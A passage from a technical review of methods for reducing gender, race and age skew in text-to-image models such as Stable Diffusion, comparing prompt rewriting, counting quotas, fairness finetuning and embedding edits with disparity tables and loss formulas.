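When a user enters a prompt, a small language model determines which part describes a person, whether the prompt already states a protected attribute, and which of the 103 occupations is closest. The program then draws a word at random from that occupation's list and inserts it into the prompt. The team trained this model on 500 examples, including 120 prompts without people and 120 that already state an attribute, two cases missing from PreciseDebias's training data. On 100 test examples, its accuracy was 96% or higher on each of the three tasks. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and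 needs 5.4 GB of memory. Making the word lists takes about nine hours on one consumer graphics card and has to be repeated for each new image model.

Luo and colleagues then compared VersusDebias with PreciseDebias on SD 1.5. Their score is the cosine similarity between the generated and target shares, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. Even a batch of only men scores 71 against a 50/50 target.

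| Prompts | Method | Gender | Race | Age | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From BIGbench | SD 1.5 | 91.4 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 72.0 |
| From BIGbench | PreciseDebias | 86.9 | 95.6 | 54.1 | 80.1 |
| From BIGbench | VersusDebias | 95.1 | 87.6 | 73.2 | 85.9 |
| From PreciseDebias | SD 1.5 | 85.3 | 58.9 | 51.8 | 66.0 |
| From PreciseDebias | PreciseDebias | 77.8 | 80.6 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| From PreciseDebias | VersusDebias | 91.7 | 72.7 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

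PreciseDebias did better than VersusDebias on race in both sets of prompts. The testers had given it the same global race figures that they used for scoring, so this result shows what the method can do with a suitable target but is little evidence of how well the original US version works. On gender, it scored worse than SD 1.5 without debiasing. This is expected from the nurse criticism when the target is the gender split of each occupation's workforce, and scoring against equal shares might well reverse the result. Much of VersusDebias's overall lead comes from age, which PreciseDebias doesn't try to change.

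The conditions also favoured VersusDebias, which chose its word lists using the same similarity measure and kind of targets as the test, with labels from the same vision-language model. If that model tends to mistake middle-aged faces for elderly ones, for example, VersusDebias will adjust to the wrong labels and the test won't reveal the error. The paper also gives the age score on the BIGbench prompts as 73.2 in this comparison and 77.2 elsewhere, a difference too small to change the ranking. In the later BiasIG benchmark, which didn't include VersusDebias, PreciseDebias had the highest total of the three main methods.

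VersusDebias also raised the overall score of newer image models, from 76.7 to 89.8 for SDXL and from 71.8 to 88.1 for PixArt-Σ, which has a different architecture. PixArt-Σ started slightly below SD 1.5 but finished slightly above it, which the team attributes to PixArt-Σ following prompts more closely.

### DebiasPI: counting down to a target

Like Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias and VersusDebias rely on random draws, which can miss the target in a small batch. Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *DebiasPI* by keeping count. They designed the method for a newsroom editor who uses a commercial image generator and can't retrain it, and tested it on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

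The user sets a number of images for each group. DALL-E 3 receives a headline and the list of groups, picks a group and draws the person. The program then reduces that group's number by one, and when the number reaches zero, it instructs DALL-E 3 to stop using that group. The program can identify who is in an image either by prompting DALL-E 3 to report what it drew or by using a separate classifier.

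The team used ChatGPT to write 200 neutral headlines about career success. Without intervention, DALL-E 3 drew a man for 197 of them. A prompt that listed both genders as options reduced the share of men to 71%, and an explicit request for a 50/50 split reduced it to 56%, so most of the improvement came from instructions alone. DebiasPI closed the remaining gap by counting. In a run of 50 images with a target of 90% women, it produced 45 women and 5 men, which a separate classifier confirmed. With equal targets for nine racial categories, each category got five or six images.

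The program is almost guaranteed to hit the target numbers because it keeps removing options until the quotas are full. It is harder to establish that the images match their labels, and Bonna and colleagues report no separate check for the race counts. They also say they met a target of 90% White faces exactly, but they got 40 out of 50, which is 80%.

Counting can't fully control skin tone. Even with a target skewed heavily towards light skin, DALL-E 3 didn't produce the four palest shades on a ten-point scale. Individual images can also contain stereotypes even when the totals are correct. When the team gave DALL-E 3 a list of groups without counting, 93 of 200 images had two panels, showing the person before and after success. In 14 of them the skin tone changed between panels, always from darker to lighter. The team then had to ask for a single person in each image.

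Counting works well for an editor who needs a set of 50 pictures. It helps less if someone wants only one, because the early images follow the model's usual bias until a quota is filled. Bonna and colleagues recommend splitting the set into smaller groups with their own quotas, which helps, but a public image service would have to keep a running count across its users.

### Rewriting on newer image models

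Feedback hasn't made rewriting reliable on newer models. In *KG-FairDiff*'s own method, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using a database of about 1,200 facts about stereotypes and cultures. It then scores the new prompt, without checking any images, and tries again if the score is too low. By the paper's own figures, racial skew over the whole set of images fell on three of the eight image models tested and rose on five, although the paper claims consistent improvement. (Two of those five, both from OpenAI, have identical figures throughout, which suggests a copying error.) On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the gender deviation rose from 0.04 to 0.18. *KG-FairDiff* attributes such failures partly to conflicts between the added descriptions and diversity measures already built into the models.

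Vague wording reduces bias even less. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) tested a rewriter that turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings". On its bias measure, where lower is better, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.859 to 0.850, while the score of SANA 1.5, another recent model, rose from 0.857 to 0.862. That rewrite names no group for the image model to draw, so the result isn't evidence against adding a specific word, as PreciseDebias does. Both image models use a language model to interpret prompts, and changing its built-in instructions worked better, with scores of 0.804 and 0.746 respectively.

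## Finetuning the model towards a target distribution

Fairness finetuning changes the weights of the image model, so an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of the face of a firefighter" produces the target mix without a lookup table or prompt rewriting. Shen and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and Sea AI Lab, developed it for SD 1.5 and presented it at ICLR 2024. During training, the model generates a batch of images for one prompt, a classifier labels the faces, and the program adjusts the weights to bring the batch closer to the target.

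After training, the finetuned model generates images as usual. Who appears for a given prompt depends on the starting noise, and training changes which noise leads to which person. Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias instead use a separate random draw to choose who appears in each image.

### The alignment loss

Training requires a loss, a number that gets smaller as the output gets closer to what the developer wants. Pairwise disparity doesn't work as a loss because it is calculated from counts of labels. A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves every count the same, so the disparity can't show which way to adjust the weights. Shen and colleagues instead give each image in the batch a target label and train the model towards those labels, using what they call the distributional alignment loss.

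To choose the labels, the program draws one random label per image from the target distribution, which for a 50/50 target amounts to flipping coins. It then pairs the labels with the images so that the images have to change as little as possible:

σ* = the pairing σ that minimises Σ |p(i) − u(σᵢ)|, summed over all images i

Here p(i) is the classifier's list of probabilities for image i, such as (0.9, 0.1) for a face that is 90% likely to be a man's. The drawn labels u(1), u(2) and so on are each (1, 0) for a man or (0, 1) for a woman. Finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total change is called optimal transport.

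Suppose the classifier labels all four firefighters in a batch as men, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. If the coin flips come up two men and two women, the pairing that changes the predictions least gives the "woman" labels to the last two images. The number of "woman" labels can vary, but they always go to the least male-looking images first. The fourth image therefore gets one if at least one flip comes up "woman", which happens 15 times in 16. The third image needs at least two (11 times in 16), the second at least three (5 times in 16), and the first all four (once in 16).

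| Image | Probability of "man" | Chance of a "woman" label | Likelier label | Confidence in that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.06 | man | 0.94 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.31 | man | 0.69 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.69 | woman | 0.69 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.94 | woman | 0.94 |

Each image takes its likelier label, but the loss includes it only if the confidence reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in the gender experiment. A and D pass, while B and C drop out. The loss is then

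L_align = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability of the target label), summed over the images that pass

where N is the batch size. Image A adds only 0.02 to the sum because it already looks like a man. Image D adds 0.92 because the classifier gives "woman" a probability of just 0.40. Dividing the total by four gives a loss of about 0.23, nearly all of it from D, so the update mainly pushes the model to draw a woman from D's starting noise.

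The threshold leaves out images near the dividing line. The classifier gives B and C almost the same score for "man", but a fixed split of two men and two women would push them in opposite directions over a difference of 0.05. In the gender experiment, which used batches of 24, the same calculation labels ten images "woman" and ten "man", and leaves out the four in between. If a batch already contains twelve clear men and twelve clear women, the labels match the classifier's predictions and the loss is close to zero.

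With four racial groups, the images have no single order, so the program can estimate each image's odds by averaging over many random draws. A 70/30 target changes only the odds of the draws. As with PreciseDebias, though, the weights store the target, so changing it requires retraining the model.

### Preserving the picture and the face

Any change that moves the classifier's output towards the target reduces the alignment loss, even if it ruins the picture, so Shen and colleagues add two more losses.

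For the image loss, an untouched copy of SD 1.5 generates a picture from the same prompt and the same starting noise. The program compares the two pictures using CLIP and DINO, an image model that learned from pictures without captions:

L_img = (1/N) · Σ [(1 − CLIP similarity) + (1 − DINO similarity)]

The weight on this loss depends on whether the person needs to change. In the gender experiment, it is 8 if the original picture already shows the target sex. Otherwise, it is 1.6 for the area outside the face and 0.32 for the face. In the example, changes to A's face would therefore be weighted 25 times as heavily as changes to D's.

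The face loss compares each generated face with the most similar one in a collection of real photographs and penalises the difference, which discourages distorted faces. The full loss is

L = L_align + λ_img · L_img + λ_face · L_face

where each λ is a weight. If an image contains several faces, the alignment and face losses use the largest. If it contains none, only the image loss applies, so a picture of a dishwashing machine would simply stay as it was.

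### Why the exact gradient fails

All three losses apply to the finished image, but the weights affect it at each of about 20 generation steps. The program has to work backwards through those steps to find the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change with each weight. Ordinary diffusion training doesn't have to do this because it computes the loss on one noise prediction at a time.

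Shen and colleagues tried the exact gradient on a simple task, learning a prompt that reproduces one fixed picture. After 1,000 rounds of training, the loss had not fallen at all. The formula for the gradient explains why. For the final latent z₀ and the U-Net weights θ, it is

dz₀/dθ = −Σ Aₜ · Bₜ · ∂ε(t)/∂θ, summed over all steps t

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the noise prediction at step t. Aₜ is the share of that prediction in the final latent. Bₜ covers the knock-on effects, because a different prediction changes the latent, and the latent is the U-Net's input at every later step:

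Bₜ = Π [I − (βₛ / √(1 − ᾱₛ)) · ∂ε(s)/∂zₛ], multiplied over the steps s that remain after t

Here βₛ sets the amount of noise for step s, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Since Bₜ has one factor for each remaining step, it can grow exponentially. If each factor multiplied an effect by 1.5, 19 factors would multiply it by about 2,200. The earliest steps of generation then far outweigh the rest, and their contribution varies widely between images. When the team estimated the size of the terms, both the scale and the variance rose steeply towards the noisy end of the process.

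Their adjusted gradient sets Aₜ to 1 and Bₜ to I:

(dz₀/dθ)adjusted = −Σ ∂ε(t)/∂θ

The code treats the latent at each step as a fixed input, so every step contributes its direct effect with equal weight and the indirect effects disappear. On the same one-picture task, the loss now fell. Removing Bₜ was enough to make training work, and setting Aₜ to 1 made it steadier.

The adjusted gradient is an approximation, and it could point the wrong way if the indirect effects of a change outweighed its direct effect, but it works in practice. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) also found that the full gradient could explode when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images with higher aesthetic scores, so they computed it through only the last few steps. Using just the final step gave the best results for the computation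 spent.

Their full gradient still trained the model, though less efficiently, so the failure that Shen and colleagues observed isn't universal. The two teams used different sampling methods and trained different parts of the model, which may explain the difference. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which fits several such methods into one framework, describes the full gradient as unbiased but too memory-intensive at scale.

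Including the early steps in the adjusted gradient probably helps fairness, because *LightFair* found little benefit from late changes in its switching test. A gradient from the last step alone would measure the effect of the weights when little about the person can still change.

### LoRA and the choice of what to train

Finetuning every weight would take a lot of memory, so Shen and colleagues use LoRA, the technique that also trained PreciseDebias's rewriter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it for large language models (this is a different Shen). A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

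h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small compared with d and k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. A typical matrix in SD 1.5's text encoder is 768 × 768 and contains 589,824 numbers. At rank 50, the setting in the fairness experiments, B and A together contain 76,800. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, so generation takes no longer than before.

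LoRA can finetune the text encoder, the U-Net or both. The team also tried training only five soft tokens, which are vectors that don't correspond to any word and go in front of every prompt. The table shows the gender disparity for each choice and the CLIP similarity between the new images and SD 1.5's originals, where 1 means identical.

| Part trained | Gender disparity | Similarity to the originals |
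|---|---|---|
| None (SD 1.5) | .67 | |
| Five soft tokens | .24 | .70 |
| Text encoder | .23 | .77 |
| U-Net | .22 | .90 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | .17 | .80 |

Training five soft tokens worked almost as well as finetuning the text encoder, although the tokens contain only 3,840 numbers. So few numbers can't have added much information about what a female mechanic looks like. SD 1.5 could presumably draw one already if given a different description of the person.

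Shen and colleagues advise against training the U-Net, although it scores best of the single components in the table, removing slightly more bias and changing the pictures least. In the images they looked at, training the U-Net sometimes spoiled the texture of facial skin. It also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one sex and the lead author saw as the other. The model had overfitted to the classifier, learning to change the label without changing the person.

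The U-Net directly controls fine detail, so training it can find small changes in texture that shift the classifier's output. The text encoder only supplies the description that guides the U-Net, which makes such changes harder to find. The U-Net's similarity of .90 may be a sign of this problem, because an image needs to change less to be misclassified than to show a different person.

The team scored the results with classifiers they trained separately from those in the loss. This guards against the quirks of a single network, but networks trained on similar photographs can share weaknesses. The paper gives examples of mislabelled faces but not their frequency, so the U-Net's .22 may overstate the improvement. Clark and colleagues saw a related failure, known as reward hacking, when their model eventually produced nearly identical pictures that all scored highly.

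### Results for unseen occupations

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues applied LoRA to the text encoder and trained on prompts for 1,000 occupations, all in the form "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". They used another ten occupations for validation and 50 more for testing. Separate runs targeted gender, race, and both together, each aiming for equal shares of every group. The bottom row repeats the scores a perfectly balanced model would get by chance.

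| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | .67 | .42 | .21 |
| Finetuned for gender | .23 | .44 | .20 |
| Finetuned for race | .74 | .12 | .14 |
| Finetuned for both | .16 | .09 | .06 |
| Balanced model, by chance | about .10 | about .06 | about .03 |

The joint version's gender disparity of .16 corresponds to an average split of 58% to 42%, and part of that remaining gap is sampling error. The CLIP score for how well the images match their prompts stayed at .39. The joint version's disparities were lower than those of every other method in the same experiment.

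Results varied by occupation. For "electrical and electronics repairer", gender disparity fell from .84 to .11 and racial disparity from .48 to .10. SD 1.5 already drew cardiologists as half men and half women, and the finetuned model's gender disparity for them was .10, no more than chance would produce. The improvement for "senator" was mostly in gender, as racial disparity fell only from .49, almost the maximum, to .33.

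Finetuning for race alone raised the gender disparity from .67 to .74. The increase is modest relative to the variation among occupations, so some of it may be chance. But balancing the racial groups clearly didn't balance the shares of men and women. The alignment loss for race doesn't depend on gender, so a batch split equally among four racial groups can consist entirely of men.

The joint version also did better on each attribute than the version finetuned for that attribute alone. This doesn't show that attributes are easier to correct together, because the joint run had more rounds of training and a lower confidence threshold, among other differences.

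### Free-form prompts and groups of people

The test prompts used new occupations but the same wording as the training prompts. Shen and colleagues also tested the joint version on 40 captions from a collection of web images, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Gender disparity fell from .60 to .32 (a split of about 66% to 34%), while racial disparity fell only from .39 to .30.

Some of the captions contain cultural hints, such as "English writer and essayist" or "Singapore wedding photographer". Equal shares are a questionable target for those captions, and a model that follows the prompt should not produce them. The hints can't be the whole explanation, because "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" contains none, and its racial disparity only fell from .45 to .32, while its gender disparity fell from .84 to .03. The correction for race seems to depend more on the training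 template than the correction for gender does.

If so, training on more varied prompts should help. In another run, the team combined the 1,000 occupations with 250 sports, 150 captions that describe occupations in some style or setting, and 40 descriptions of people, such as "person sitting on a rock". They tested the model on prompts of each type left out of training.

| Type of prompt | Test prompts | Gender: before and after | Race: before and after |
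|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 50 | .67, .23 | .42, .10 |
| Sports | 50 | .56, .37 | .38, .11 |
| Occupations with style or setting | 19 | .41, .31 | .37, .19 |
| Descriptions of people | 10 | .37, .18 | .36, .13 |

Racial disparity fell by about half for the styled occupations, compared with less than a quarter for the 40 captions in the earlier test. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different prompts, but it fits the idea that the earlier version learned its racial correction from too narrow a set. Gender balance improved less for these captions and for sports.

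With the broader training, gender disparity for ordinary occupations was .23, worse than the .16 in the joint version trained only on occupations. The model also drew more people with a mixture of male and female features, such as male-looking violinists in women's clothes and a man with pink lipstick. Nobody had asked for this, though it isn't a fault in itself, and a classifier with two categories would count each of these people as a man or a woman.

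Finetuning on single faces also reduced disparity in images of groups. For prompts describing two people, the disparity across all the faces fell from .43 to .18 for gender and from .45 to .15 for race. For prompts describing three people, it fell from .42 to .16 for gender and from .44 to .19 for race.

### Setting a target for age

Shen and colleagues used age to test an unequal target of 75% young and 25% old, with the dividing line at about 39. In SD 1.5's images for the test occupations, 20% of people were old. Finetuning for only gender and race reduced this to 15%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps SD 1.5 tends to draw women younger than men, so replacing men with women also lowers the average age.

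Adding age to the alignment loss brought the share of older people to 24.8% and hardly changed the disparities for gender and race, which were .15 and .09. A model could have met all three targets by drawing only young white women and old Black men, so the team applied the age target separately within each combination of gender and race.

Finetuning also made the share of older people more similar across occupations. Before finetuning, SD 1.5 drew only older people for "senator", and the standard deviation across occupations was 26 percentage points. Finetuning reduced the standard deviation to 9 points, so most occupations were close to the overall share of 25%, though not exactly on it.

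A target of three young people for every old one doesn't match the ages in any real senate. PreciseDebias has the same drawback because it uses a single target for every occupation. Fairness finetuning could avoid this more easily, since each training batch comes from a single prompt and its labels could be drawn from a distribution specific to the occupation, but the published experiments use one target for all occupations.

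### Effects on other prompts and on image quality

Fair Diffusion acts only on listed prompts, but a finetuned text encoder processes every prompt, including those without people. To check for damage from finetuning, Shen and colleagues took 19 prompts written by real users and generated six images for each with SD 1.5, then six more with the jointly finetuned model from the same starting noise. Most pairs looked alike. The finetuned model could still generate a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa and a dinosaur in a New York street.

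The lead author found that, after finetuning, one face had an unnatural texture and several cartoons were noisier. The finetuned model also seemed worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg, which would be a fault because correcting bias shouldn't change what a named person looks like. However, this is one person's judgement of a small sample, and the prompt misspelled the rapper's name as "snoop doog". SD 1.5 also produces unnatural images without finetuning.

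Another prompt asked for a painting of a woman. The finetuned model still drew only women, so it hadn't learned to override a stated sex in that case. It drew more Asian women than SD 1.5 did, but no more Black or Indian women. Shen and colleagues conclude that fairer results on general prompts would require training on a wider range of such prompts.

In the outside test in *LightFair*, which found almost no benefit from Fair Diffusion, fairness finetuning reduced gender disparity from .73 to .38 and racial disparity from .54 to .20. The remaining gender disparity is well above the .23 or .16 reported in the original paper, but the test used a different prompt template and different occupations.

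The racial result may be better than it looks. *LightFair* sorts faces into White, Black and Asian, while the original method aims for four equal groups, including Indian. If the testers kept the four-group target and their classifier counted every Indian face as Asian, a model that met the target exactly would still score .17.

An automatic measure of aesthetic quality fell in the same test, from 4.78 for SD 1.5 to 4.38 after finetuning for gender and 4.33 after finetuning for race. The testers list 18.3 million trainable weights for the method, about five times as many as for their own text-encoder LoRA of the same rank, so they may also have trained the U-Net, despite the advice not to.

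In contrast to the aesthetic measure, 30 people rating images on a five-point scale scored fairness finetuning higher than SD 1.5 for quality (3.6 against 3.3). They also scored it higher for fairness (3.2 against 1.9). The raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16), so the small difference in quality means little. Still, the ratings give no sign that viewers noticed the loss that the aesthetic measure recorded.

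### Computing cost

Each of the main training runs took about 48 hours on eight A100 data-centre graphics cards, or 384 card-hours, far more than VersusDebias needs. The run that included age took 56 hours. The runs took this long even with several measures to save computing resources, such as storing the model in 16-bit numbers and generating each image in about 20 steps.

The developer finetunes the model only once, whereas Fair Diffusion adds computing time to every image. *LightFair* reports that a generation step takes 0.070 seconds with fairness finetuning and 0.118 seconds with Fair Diffusion, a difference of 2.4 seconds over 50 steps. If we ignore that the two papers used different graphics cards, the time saved exceeds the training time after roughly 580,000 images. A popular image service would soon generate that many, but an advertising agency probably never would. The agency could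 avoid the training by downloading the weights that Shen and colleagues have released, provided that it uses SD 1.5 and wants one of their targets.

Finetuning can also work without computing a gradient through the generation steps. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, from the AI company Runway, describes finetuning SD 1.5 on synthetic pictures made from prompts that combine many ethnicities, genders, ages and professions. The mix of people in those pictures replaces the alignment loss. Runway reports that its group fairness measure improved by 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone. These percentages don't convert into pairwise disparities, so they can't show which kind of finetuning removes more bias. Unlike using the alignment loss, training on generated pictures risks teaching the model any stereotypes in how those pictures show each group.

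## Editing text representations and internal activations

Some methods fall between rewriting the prompt and finetuning the image model. They make a small, targeted change to the text encoder's output, the U-Net weights that process that output, the U-Net's activations or its noise prediction. The earliest ones remove gender from the prompt's representation, and most did poorly on SD 1.5. Later ones, which nudge each image towards a group or move the prompt's vector to a point midway between groups, have worked better.

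### Removing a gender direction

Differences between text vectors often carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "a photo of a man" from the vector for "a photo of a woman" gives a direction that roughly represents gender. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, then projecting it out of a text vector z means subtracting the part of z that lies along it:

z′ = z − (z · v) v

The dot product z · v measures how far a prompt lies towards either end of the direction v. It might be −0.6 for "mechanic" and 0.5 for "nurse". The projection sets it to 0 for both and leaves the components of z perpendicular to v unchanged.

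DebiasVL, which Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a list of training occupations to compute such a projection and applies it to the text vectors. Concept Algebra, also from 2023, projects the biased direction out of the U-Net's noise prediction rather than the text vectors.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes weights in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the U-Net. These layers multiply the text vectors by matrices of weights. Given a list of words to correct, UCE computes new matrices in closed form, using a formula instead of many rounds of training.

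A much simpler intervention is to add an ethical sentence to the prompt, as Hritik Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022. One example is the "irrespective of their gender" wording in the firefighter comparison. This wording doesn't specify which group to draw, so it works only if the text encoder and U-Net respond to its meaning.

### Results on SD 1.5

Shen and colleagues compared all four with fairness finetuning on the same 50 occupations. The table shows the pairwise disparity for the attribute each run was meant to correct, and how similar the images from the gender run were to SD 1.5's originals.

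| Method | Gender | Race | Similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD 1.5) | .67 | .42 | |
| debiasVL | .98 | .38 | .63 |
| UCE | .59 | .40 | .83 |
| Ethical sentence | .56 | .37 | .68 |
| Concept Algebra | .47 | not tested | .84 |

Fairness finetuning lowered the disparity to .23 for gender and .12 for race. Concept Algebra came closest on gender, at .47, which is an average split of about 74% to 26%. None of the other methods lowered the racial disparity by more than .05. Concept Algebra and UCE preserved the original pictures best, partly because they replaced fewer people.

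DebiasVL made the gender skew much worse, raising the disparity to .98, which means a split of 99% to 1%. The standard deviation was only .10, so the images for nearly every occupation showed a single sex. Even the run that targeted race raised the gender disparity, to .84.

Chuang and colleagues developed debiasVL on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 80 training occupations and a shorter prompt, so Shen and colleagues varied the model, the training occupations and the prompt. The table shows the gender disparity on their test occupations.

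| Model and prompt | No debiasing | 80 training occupations | 1,000 training occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1, "A photo of a …" | .66 | .52 | .78 |
| SD 2.1, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | .67 | .49 | .49 |
| SD 1.5, "A photo of a …" | .61 | .92 | .38 |
| SD 1.5, "a photo of the face of a …, a person" | .67 | .99 | .98 |

debiasVL reduced the skew in four of the eight combinations and increased it in the other four. With the short prompt, a longer list of training occupations helped on SD 1.5 but hurt on SD 2.1. Anyone using debiasVL would therefore need to test it on their own model with each prompt wording they plan to use.

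On the 40 captions from web images, debiasVL raised the gender disparity from .60 to .84, while UCE and the ethical sentence both lowered it to .51.

### Why removing a direction doesn't balance the output

A simplified model shows how a projection can backfire. Suppose an image shows a woman whenever the sum of two numbers is above 0. The prompt sets one number, and the starting noise sets the other, which varies between images along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If SD 1.5 draws an occupation as 83.5% men, the prompt number for that occupation is about −1. An even split requires a prompt number of exactly 0.

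Projection removes one contribution to the prompt number. The rest of the prompt still contributes, because the U-Net has learned whether men or women tend to appear with a uniform, a workshop or the phrase "a photo of the face of". If the remaining contributions add up to 2.3, 99% of the images show women, and if they add up to −2.3, 99% show men. The U-Net can therefore still draw one gender far more often than the other, even though projection has made every occupation's text vector equally neutral.

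An edit can also overcorrect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion*, tested UCE on 35 professions, with 120 images of each profession in five styles and settings. The majority sex reversed for 28 of them. Women fell from 98% to 3% of nurses and rose from 2% to 97% of farmers. The published shares imply that the average gender disparity still fell from .65 to .41, so UCE scored better than plain SD 1.5 even though it mostly replaced one stereotype with its opposite.

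In a separate test of eight professions, Kim and colleagues removed those eight from UCE's list of words to correct. UCE then reduced the disparity only from .81 to .80. The list for the larger test probably included the professions. If so, UCE over-corrects the words on its list and has almost no effect on others.

*LightFair* also reran these methods, on six occupations. UCE raised the gender disparity from .73 to .78 on SD 1.5 and from .85 to .90 on SD 2.1, but lowered the racial disparity from .54 to .44 and from .63 to .50. *LightFair* ran DebiasVL only on SD 2.1, where it worked much better than it had on SD 1.5 in the earlier test, with disparities of .43 for gender and .49 for race. Adding the ethical sentence gave disparities of .46 for gender and .37 for race on SD 1.5, and .42 and .55 on SD 2.1, where it did about as well on gender as DebiasVL.

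### Weak guidance

Kim and colleagues argue that SD 1.5 can generate a balanced mix of people, but that a neutral prompt pulls it too strongly towards the majority group. When they tested this by lowering the guidance scale, the majority group's share fell for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, but the images also matched their prompts less well. Adding random noise to the text vectors had the same two effects, for race as well as gender.

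They also took generated pictures of the less common sex, covered them in noise and ran the model on them with a neutral prompt. The less common sex appeared more often than in ordinary generation. They conclude that some starting noise leads to a female doctor without any mention of gender, but that ordinary sampling rarely picks it. This evidence is weaker, because a noised picture of a woman may keep a faint trace of her that the model could be recovering.

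Their method, weak guidance, picks a group k at random for each image, such as "female", and computes its direction in the text encoder's output:

aₖ = E(k) − E("")

E is the text encoder and "" is an empty prompt. The program adds this direction to part of the encoded prompt c:

ĉ = c + m · aₖ

The text encoder always produces the same number of vectors, so an end marker and padding fill the space after a short prompt. The mask m is 0 for the prompt's words and 1 from the end marker onwards. The U-Net then receives c and ĉ at alternate steps. Leaving the vectors for the prompt's words unchanged and using the original vectors at half of the steps both help preserve the prompt's meaning.

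Weak guidance needs no training and no lookup table. Unlike Fair Diffusion, it also takes no extra computing time, because it changes only the U-Net's input. The method differs slightly for SD 2, where changing only the end of the prompt had too little effect, so the team dropped the mask and used the original vectors at just one step in three.

The table shows the share of the less common sex in 1,000 images per profession from SD 1.5. It includes the team's reruns of Fair Diffusion and fairness finetuning.

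| Profession | Sex counted | SD 1.5 | Weak guidance | Fair Diffusion | Fairness finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | women | 3% | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| Doctor | women | 8% | 37% | 50% | 20% |
| Pilot | women | 15% | 39% | 74% | 26% |
| Technician | women | 1% | 16% | 55% | 17% |
| Fashion designer | men | 8% | 46% | 33% | 17% |
| Librarian | men | 19% | 41% | 30% | 54% |
| Teacher | men | 22% | 47% | 21% | 23% |
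| Nurse | men | 1% | 3% | 16% | 21% |

Weak guidance reduced the average gender disparity from .81 to .34. It had little effect for nurses, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when the training data is severely skewed. They also chose professions for which SD 1.5 exaggerates the skew in its training data by roughly ten percentage points or more, and a method that weakens the prompt's influence should do especially well on those.

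The improvement was smaller in the other tests. In the larger test of 35 professions, the disparity fell from .65 to .43, and every generated construction worker was still a man. For the original eight professions, the disparity fell from .89 to .68 on SD 2 and from .73 to .52 on SDXL.

The race evaluation used five groups (White, Black, Indian, Asian and Latino) and tested only the paper's own method. The published shares give an average pairwise disparity of .26 for SD 1.5 and .14 with weak guidance, out of a maximum of .40 for five groups. CLIP labeled the images and classified half of SD 1.5's CEOs as Latino and only 9% as White. Other audits of Stable Diffusion make that hard to believe, so the racial improvement is much less certain than the gender one.

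### Directions inside the U-Net

Other methods edit the activations at the U-Net's narrowest point, known as the h-space, which encode a picture's content more than its fine detail. SelfDisc, by Hang Li and colleagues (2024), learns vectors for concepts such as "female" and adds them to these activations during generation. Balancing Act, by Rishubh Parihar and colleagues (2024), trains a small network to predict from the activations which mix of groups the images will show, then uses the prediction to steer generation towards a target mix.

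In the eight-profession test by Kim and colleagues, SelfDisc reduced the average gender disparity from .81 to .49. The whole improvement came from the four male-dominated professions. With SelfDisc, women made up 50% of the doctors, but the share of men fell in all four female-dominated professions, including from 22% to 8% among teachers. SelfDisc seems to have added women regardless of which gender dominated the profession.

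In the *LightFair* test, Balancing Act reduced the disparity on SD 1.5 from .73 to .41 for gender and from .54 to .34 for race. Its extra network slows generation to 0.138 seconds per step, which is even slower than Fair Diffusion.

### Fair Mapping and LightFair

Fair Mapping also alters the text encoder's output. When its detector finds a prompt that needs correcting, a small linear network maps the prompt's text vectors to a debiased version. The network has 0.79 million trainable weights, far fewer than fairness finetuning uses. *LightFair* found no official code and tested its own version, which reduced the gender disparity on SD 1.5 from .73 to .46 and the racial disparity from .54 to .34. Some details of the original method were missing, so the original might score differently.

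LightFair finetunes the text encoder with LoRA but avoids the slow part of fairness finetuning, backpropagating through the generation steps. Instead, it uses CLIP's shared space for text and pictures. In that space, the vector for "CEO" lies closer to the average vector for pictures of men, and the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the average for pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, a larger difference between an occupation's distances to the two averages was associated with a stronger gender skew in the generated images.

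LightFair trains the text encoder to close that gap. If t is the vector for the neutral prompt, w is the average vector for pictures of women in the occupation and m is the average for men, the main loss for two groups comes to

ℓₒ = ½ · |s(t, w) − s(t, m)|

where s is cosine similarity. The full loss is

ℓ = ℓₒ + λ₁ · ℓ_q + λ₂ · ℓ_reg

The term ℓ_q penalises any difference between how well "female doctor" matches pictures of female doctors and how well "male doctor" matches pictures of male doctors. The term ℓ_reg keeps the neutral prompt close to the centre of all the pictures. The finetuned encoder takes over after the first quarter of the generation process.

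*LightFair* includes a proof that equal distances produce equal shares. The proof assumes that the probability of drawing group i falls with the distance dᵢ between the prompt and that group:

P(i) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ρ²) / Σ exp(−dₖ² / 2ρ²), summed over all groups k

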